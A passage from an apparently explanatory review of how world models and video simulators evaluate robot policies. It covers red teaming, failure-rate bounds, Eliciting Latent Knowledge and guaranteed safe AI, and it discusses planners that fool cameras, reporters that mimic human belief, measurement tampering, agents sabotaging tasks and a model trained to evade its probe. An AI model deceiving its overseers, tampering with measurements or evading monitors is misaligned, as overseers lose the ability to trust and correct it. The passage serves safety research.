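Audits correct the score but don't change the world model. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses real episodes to correct the model while a policy trains in it. The system returns to a decision point in a real or imagined attempt, tries other actions from there in the world model, and trains the policy to prefer those that lead to success. Meanwhile, one real robot runs the latest policy, and the system repeatedly retrains the world model on the robot's successes and failures.

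The initial world model had learned mainly from expert demonstrations. Luo and colleagues give the example of a wooden block that stays upright in the model when it should topple. The search could exploit that error and label the move a success. A real attempt at the move would show the block falling, and the next round of retraining would include that attempt.

They compared the full system with a version that kept the world model frozen:

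| Task | Real trials per version | Frozen world model | Retrained world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a block from a tower | 150 | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Toss a ball into a bucket | 90 | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| Tabletop curling against a person | 135 | 52.6% | 64.4% |

With the frozen model, training barely improved on the starting policy in ball tossing (25.6%) and curling (51.1%). The advantage of retraining is about two standard errors on each of those tasks and less than one on the block task. Together, the results are good evidence that retraining helps, though each seems to come from a single training run. Retraining required eight hours on one robot and 48 data-centre GPUs.

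The generated videos suggest why retraining helped. In one curling episode, after a stone had stopped at the centre of the target, the frozen model moved it to the edge, which would change the score of the shot. The retrained model kept the stone in place. It also reproduced all 64 recorded curling episodes more accurately, but those episodes were in its training data.

Luo and colleagues also tested the judge by replaying the actions from eight failed block attempts in the world model, five times each. The judge classified none of the 40 videos as successes. This is reassuring about ordinary failures, but the replayed actions came from attempts that had visibly failed, whereas a search that exploits the model would favour actions whose videos look successful.

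Ma and Zhao argue that an audit applies only to the model it tested, so a world model needs a new audit each time it is retrained. Retraining on one policy's episodes may also make the model more accurate for that policy than for its rivals, and this difference in error could change how the policies rank.

### The least a laboratory should report

The direct measure of exploitation is what Yu and colleagues call the exploitability gap. For a policy $\hat\pi$ optimized in the world model, it is

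$$\text{XGap} = \hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi),$$

the predicted value minus the real one. Among the roughly forty papers in their survey, they found essentially none that reported it. Papers that train policies in a world model usually report the final success rate on the robot, which doesn't show how far the model's prediction was off.

Yu and colleagues propose a minimum of three tests on real robots. The first two, described earlier, compare different actions from matched starting positions and a few policies of clearly different strength, with confidence intervals on the results. In the third, the laboratory runs the action sequences that the model scored highest after optimization and reports whether they succeed on the robot.

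Running those sequences is the test for exploitation that needs the fewest real trials, because it runs them where the model is most likely to be wrong. Yu and colleagues acknowledge its limits. It uses a handful of trials instead of a systematic search for the model's worst errors, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of 74%.

The optimizer's curse produces a positive gap even when no policy exploits the model, so a positive gap alone does not prove exploitation. In the example with 32 policies, the winner's predicted rate was 7.3 points too high even though no policy had trained in the model. A laboratory can separate the two effects by also measuring the gap for the winner of a similar-sized pool of policies that were never optimized against the model.

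## Can an imagined trial show that a policy is safe?

An engineer might use a world model to support three claims about safety: that policy A is safer than policy B, that policy A has a particular dangerous failure, or that policy A is safe enough to use around people.

Comparing policies A and B requires the least accuracy from the model. If A knocks over a glass in 1% of trials and B in 2%, about 1,200 rollouts of each would put the gap at two standard errors, and any error that affects both policies equally cancels out. Finding a dangerous failure requires the model to be right about one particular scene, so its mistakes can't average out. Showing that A is safe enough requires the model to get A's failure rate right across all the situations the robot will meet, including rare ones. A model that shows only half of all accidents could still rank the two policies correctly and expose some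 real failures, but both policies' accident rates would appear to be half their true values.

### Red teaming in the Veo simulator

Red teaming means deliberately searching for a system's failures. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the team did this for the policy that had performed best in ordinary scenes. They generated pairs of an image and a request for a two-armed robot at a table. Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as a critic, and the team kept a pair only if it met three conditions:

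1. The scene contains something hazardous for the robot to handle, such as a sharp knife, a hot object or a full glass.
2. Nobody could work out the safe action from the image alone or the request alone.
3. The request leaves something open, such as which bottle to pick up, where to put it or how to hold it, or a person is in the robot's workspace.

The filter removes requests that are dangerous however the policy carries them out, such as an instruction to pour bleach onto an electronic device. A separate safety layer could refuse such a request without any rollout. In the remaining scenes, safety depends on how the policy moves.

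The study describes two unsafe behaviours in detail. Told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot reached for the block and touched a person's hand. Told to close a laptop, it shut the lid without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team rebuilt both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

This is good evidence that a video model can find real failures, but the study doesn't report how many scenes the team tried, how often the policy behaved unsafely or how many predicted failures didn't happen on the robot. Both failures were also relatively easy to simulate. The policy ignored a hazard, so the model mainly had to show the arm following its commands. A full glass slipping out of a loose grip would be harder to simulate because it depends on contact, which the team names as a remaining weakness. In one of their videos, an object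 appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. An eight-second rollout would also be too short to show the robot knocking a cup off the table a minute after leaving it near the edge.

*WorldEval* makes a broader claim with less support. Li and colleagues describe their world model as a safety detector because of one case, in which a policy raised both of the robot's arms straight up and the generated video collapsed into a mosaic. They suggest that the policy's internal features were too poorly learned for the world model to interpret. The collapse may be a useful warning that something is unusual, but the model didn't predict any harm. A harmless but unfamiliar movement might produce the same mosaic, while a harmful but familiar one, such as closing a laptop on scissors, might produce a clear video.

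### What a clean record proves

Engineers can check a predicted failure by staging the scene with props and watching what the robot does. If the robot behaves safely, the false alarm has taken only a few hours of their time. If the rollouts show no failure, the engineers have no particular scene to check. The policy may be safe, or nobody may have generated the right scene, or the model may have wrongly predicted success.

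Even perfect trials prove less than one might expect. If a policy fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Eighty trials without a failure, the number of scenes in the main Veo comparison, would leave room for a failure rate of 3.7%. Three thousand would leave room for 0.1%.

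Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. A car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of such a record, so 95% confidence would take about three million miles without an intervention. They add that the conclusion holds only while conditions stay the same, and could fail if human drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars.

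In a world model, the bound needs another term. Let $s$ be the share of real failures that the model shows and the judge recognises. The rollouts then reveal failures at a rate of only $sp$, and a clean record shows that

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{s\,n}.$$

With $s = 0.1$, 3,000 clean rollouts bound the failure rate at 1% instead of 0.1%. In Xu and colleagues' test with failed cup movements, $s$ was just under one half even for ordinary failures. Nobody knows $s$ for rare accidents, because measuring it requires a collection of real accidents to replay. If the model never generates a certain kind of accident, $s$ is zero for that kind, and more rollouts don't lower the bound on its rate.

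Computing power is a smaller obstacle. At RoboWorld's speed of 86 seconds per rollout, 100 GPUs could produce three million rollouts in about a month. If none showed a failure and $s$ were 1, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in a million.

In practice, a large set of imagined trials would hardly ever be free of accidents. Suppose a policy causes one real accident in 10,000 trials, and errors in the video model produce a false one in every 100. Ten thousand rollouts would contain about 100 false accidents and one that the policy would cause in reality, and the engineers would have to tell them apart. The failure rate also depends on the mix of scenes. Red teaming concentrates on hazardous scenes, so its failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in an ordinary kitchen.

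### When accurate footage is misleading

All of this assumes that an accurate video would show whether the policy had behaved well. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers the case where it would not.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls its locks, doors and other devices. A learned predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions whose footage they would rate highly. A robot planner uses the same loop.

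Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. The search may find a sequence that lets a thief take the diamond and leaves a fake in its place, or one that makes the camera display a diamond that is no longer there. The prediction is correct in both cases, because the camera will show what looks like a diamond. An audit that ran the actions and checked the same camera would confirm the prediction.

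Christiano and colleagues recommend more cameras, which would help, but a planner that can fake one camera's footage might learn to fake footage from several. They would rather get the answer from the predictor, which must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict the footage after someone has tampered with the camera. They therefore propose training a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People would train the reporter on simple scenes where they know the answer, and hope that it also accurately reports what the predictor represents in complicated ones.

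Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond, while the human simulator reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers are identical whenever the person is right, which covers all the training scenes. They differ only when the footage would fool a person, and the reporter is needed for those cases. If the people labelling the scenes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces them.

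Christiano and colleagues then try one remedy after another, looking each time for a conceivable case in which it fails:

| Remedy | Why it might produce an honest reporter | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Have a person plan the tampering and label the result | The planner knows tricks that an observer would miss | The reporter imitates the best reasoning any human could do, and misses tricks no human understands |
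| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding | People can label harder scenes | Teaching people what the predictor knows may cost far more than training the predictor |
| Have people adopt the model that predicts best | People gain the predictor's knowledge | The best model may have no concept of a diamond |
| Penalize complexity | Translating seems simpler than simulating a person | With a large enough predictor, translating is more complex |
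| Penalize computation | A translator can look up its answer | Simulating a person's reasoning may be cheap enough |
| Penalize use of the predictor's last steps | The diamond's position comes before the final footage | The reporter can find out early what a person will believe |
| Penalize reporters that work with many predictors | A human simulator needs only the footage, which every predictor supplies | The reporter can check for the expected predictor and talk nonsense to any other |
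| Penalize inconsistent answers | A human simulator reports obvious tampering but misses the same tampering when it is hidden | The reporter can learn to pass the checks that people apply |

The remedy that penalizes the predictor's last steps can fail in a subtle way. A robber might disable the camera first and take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is disabled, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the robber hasn't yet taken it. A reporter trained to answer as early as possible could stop there and report that the diamond is safe.

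These counterexamples show that each method could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard because they want a method that keeps working as AI systems become more capable. They say their argument against consistency checks is far from watertight, and in 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

For today's robot planners, wrong footage is the more pressing problem. A video model that lets a bar jump into the gripper has no correct representation of the bar for a reporter to extract. The risk of planners deliberately exploiting a camera's blind spot grows as models improve, because a planner can do this only if its model predicts what the camera will miss. With a better model, a planner scored from overhead video might push broken glass under a cloth instead of clearing it away.

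### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested part of this problem experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four text datasets in which each example has several imperfect measurements of whether something happened. The measurements are always right in a trusted set, but in an untrusted set they sometimes all indicate success when the real outcome was failure. The task is to tell real successes from fake ones without seeing the true outcomes for the untrusted set.

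One collection is a small version of the diamond vault, written in Python. The vault is a list containing a diamond, and a "protector" and a "robber" change it with lines of code. The three measurements are how shiny the shiniest item is, how hard the hardest item is, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber removes the diamond, but an equally hard rock remains, and altered code makes the vault report the right shine and print the right word.

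The most successful method relies on detecting partial tampering, which has probably occurred when only some of the measurements indicate success. Roger and colleagues train a small classifier, or probe, on a language model's internal activations to distinguish these cases from trusted examples, then apply the probe to examples where every measurement indicates success.

The results were mixed:

- On stories about an AI system that may deceive its auditors, this method beat the others but remained far from perfect.
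- On a collection about edited text, it beat the simple baselines but fell well short of a classifier trained on the true answers.
- On computer programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong, the simple baselines did better.
- On the diamond code, four methods beat the baselines. The paper's text puts all four well below the classifier trained on the true answers, while its summary table describes them as close to it.

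*Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* describes detecting measurement tampering as probably the most important and tractable kind of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) problem. A commenter on that post objected that most important tasks don't allow several robust, independent measurements. Robots are better placed than most systems, since they often have several cameras and joint sensors. But in generated video, two camera views often disagree simply because the world model has made a mistake, which would make partial tampering hard to recognise.

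The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a related approach, which is to look for cases where the model predicts a diamond on camera for an unusual internal reason, since that reason may be tampering. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* tested such detectors on language models trained to behave differently in contexts marked "Alice" and "Bob". Detection was much worse with Llama 3.1 8B than with Mistral 7B, except on arithmetic, apparently because Llama's internal states for the two contexts were less distinct. EleutherAI called the results discouraging.

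Recent work on language models is more encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes to detect falsehoods and tested them on AI agents that sabotage their tasks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps taken after sabotage began than a separate language model monitoring the agent did. The gap was largest for one agent, at 25 to 28 percentage points.

Other work gives reasons for caution about probes. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) trained a model to evade its own probe, and recommends using the probe alongside other checks. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, in the usual test setting, ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat probes. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the model was hiding knowledge. All these experiments used language models, so the methods may not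 work on a model that predicts robot video.

### Replacing trials with proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that no amount of red teaming can guarantee safety, because the testers may miss the worst failures. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their alternative, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier can also give an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

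For the robot that reached past a person's hand, the specification might require the gripper to stay at least five centimetres from any hand. The verifier would have to cover every position the hand could reach, whereas rollouts cover only the positions someone generated. The world model could allow for every movement up to some maximum speed, so it wouldn't need to predict what the person will do, but the proof would have to hold for all of those movements.

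A video model is a poor basis for proving that a policy is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide, and a trained black-box simulator is at level 1. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law. They also grade specifications from 0 to 7, with a panel of human judges at level 1 and written rules that a black-box AI system interprets at level 2. The people and VLMs that judge robot rollouts therefore rank near the bottom of that scale too.

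A critic might say that the world is too complex for anyone to model this accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can state its own uncertainty, and the guarantee then weakens to match. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably stays safe in the model for $n$ steps stays safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

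Over 100 steps, an error probability $\epsilon$ of one in a thousand per step gives a guarantee of only about 90%, while one in a million gives 99.99%. Engineers can't get $\epsilon$ from the proof. They would have to establish it by comparing the model with reality, and they would again face the problem of rare events.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. Even if that is true, people may not be able to understand or audit such a model. The SmartVault's predictor is also accurate, but it is hard to find out what information it contains. They accept that a model of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability, so they suggest allowing for many possible behaviours. The drawback is that a car that must allow for anything another driver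 might do could hardly ever pull out of a junction. Their last reply is the most persuasive. Every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least puts those assumptions where people can check them.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme based on these ideas since 2024, and its aims have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that the agency cancelled a funding round for specialised machine learning because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably gain many of the required abilities anyway. The current programme director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that £18 million had moved to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The original plan was made in the hope of international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind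 a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Ammann now thinks countries are less likely to agree on this in time.

The programme, which ends in late 2027, is starting with cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. Software suits this approach because its code already defines most of what a proof has to cover, so there is no need to model physical objects such as cups or hands. Ammann still wants to include physical systems, but acknowledges that a direct proof about a neural network controlling a power grid may not be feasible. For such cases the programme is pursuing certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. It also plans monitors that compare incoming observations with the model while a system runs, which could catch a wrong assumption after the proof is done.

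### What regulators require of simulation

Regulators of driverless cars accept simulation as one kind of evidence among several. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the rules require manufacturers to combine virtual tests with tests on tracks and real roads, and to present a safety case, a documented argument that the system can handle the whole driving task safely.

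Rules for automated vehicles require the simulation itself to be credible. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria and that the car must drive at least as well as a competent human. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes the requirement as "validated virtual testing environments". The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, likewise requires manufacturers to demonstrate the credibility of the virtual tools they rely on.

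Manufacturers must also monitor their cars after approval and report on their performance, which can reveal dangers that earlier tests missed. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA called the rules the start of an evolving framework and warned against treating them as final proof that the technology works.

To meet such criteria with a learned world model, a manufacturer would need evidence that the model is accurate for the hazards being tested. The published results for ReSim and BirdDreams would not be enough for collision tests, because both studies relied on viewers to judge hazardous scenes or other drivers' reactions. Neither compared generated collisions or near misses with matched track tests. A manufacturer could still use such a model to choose which scenes to stage on a track, because a failure there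 counts as evidence even if the model got the details wrong.
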